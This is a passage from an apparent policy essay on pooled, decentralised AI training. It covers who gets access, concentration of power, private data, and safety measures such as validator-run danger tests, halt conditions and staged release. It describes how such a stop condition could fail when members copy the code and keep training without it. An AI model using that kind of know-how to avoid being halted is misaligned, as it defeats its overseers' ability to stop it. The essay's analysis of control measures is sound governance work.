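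His argument about smaller countries is stronger. Most countries cannot afford to train a frontier model, so their citizens depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Under the order of June 2026, for example, people outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 and had no say in the decision. Long argues that in a pooled network they could contribute machines and own part of the model. Pluralis' *A Third Path* lists "universal guaranteed access to frontier-scale models" among the benefits. But guaranteed access also means that nobody can withdraw a model if it proves dangerous.

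### Concentrated power and private data

Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could help protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers, but they take no position on whether decentralising AI is good overall. Toth and Oprisa list compute, cloud services, chips, data, talent and routes to market as causes of concentration. Pooled training mainly addresses the shortage of compute, so a network could train a good model and still depend on large companies to reach customers.

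Pooled training might also use private data, such as conversations, car sensor readings and security-camera recordings. Owners are reluctant to hand these to an AI company, but each could train on its own data and share only the resulting updates. The data would not have to cross a border, which could help countries cooperate. The largest pooled runs have not tested this, because their organisers chose mostly public text. Updates can reveal something about the data used to produce them, so the owners would need further protection.

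Few of these benefits require a model that nobody can stop. Ten hospitals could train a model on their patients' records, publish the method and share control through a jointly owned company that could still switch the model off. An open network would suit them less well, since they would not want strangers taking part.

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging pooled models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what is already available. Covenant-72B added little risk, because people could already download better models. By this standard, a pooled model would add much more if it gave everyone an ability that companies had so far kept behind safeguards.

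### When recall is impossible

If nobody can withdraw a model after its release, the network's participants need to decide in advance what would stop its training. Validators could test the model at regular intervals for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model exceeded a set limit, the software would stop accepting and paying for updates until an independent group allowed training to continue.

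The network would need reliable tests, a limit with a wide safety margin, and validators who do not lose money when training stops. It would also need to avoid false alarms. Pluralis-8B saved its stages about 120 times. If validators had tested the model each time, and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run would have had a 70% chance of stopping at least once. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would reduce that to about 1%.

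Whoever controls the network's software could remove the condition, so several independent parties would have to hold the keys. Members could still copy the code and continue without the condition, especially in a network like Covenant-72B's, where every node holds the model that has just failed the test. The condition would work better if the model were split among members, because no member could continue alone.

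Pluralis-8B had rules for technical faults. For example, a node shut itself down if its calculations produced invalid numbers or if it failed two of its last three attempts to average weights. The public dashboard showed the model's scores on standard tests during training, so safety tests could feasibly be added. It is unclear, however, whether any pooled network has a rule to stop training when a model becomes dangerous.

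Staged release gives a developer time to find problems before it loses control of the model. The developer offers the model to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong, and publishes the weights last, if at all. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, only American organisations approved by the government got access. ABC News reports that OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for a time.

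A pooled network can stage a release only if contributors do not already have the whole model. That rules out Covenant-72B's design but not Pluralis-8B's. A network that never released its weights could also start with a few customers, but someone would need the power to refuse the rest. It is unclear whether any pooled network has planned a staged release for safety reasons.

The remaining option is to make society better able to withstand dangerous models. Companies can repair software flaws before attackers find them, banks can confirm large payments through a second channel, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures work no matter who trained the model or where it runs. However, no network can adopt them for society. Governments and businesses have to do that, and they need money and early warning.

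Pooled models have so far trailed the frontier by long enough to give defenders time to prepare. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B almost three years after Meta released it, so defenders had that long to learn what such a model could do. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences are good enough. But defences against some threats, such as a new biological weapon, could take longer to build than the lag lasts, and better training methods could shorten the lag.
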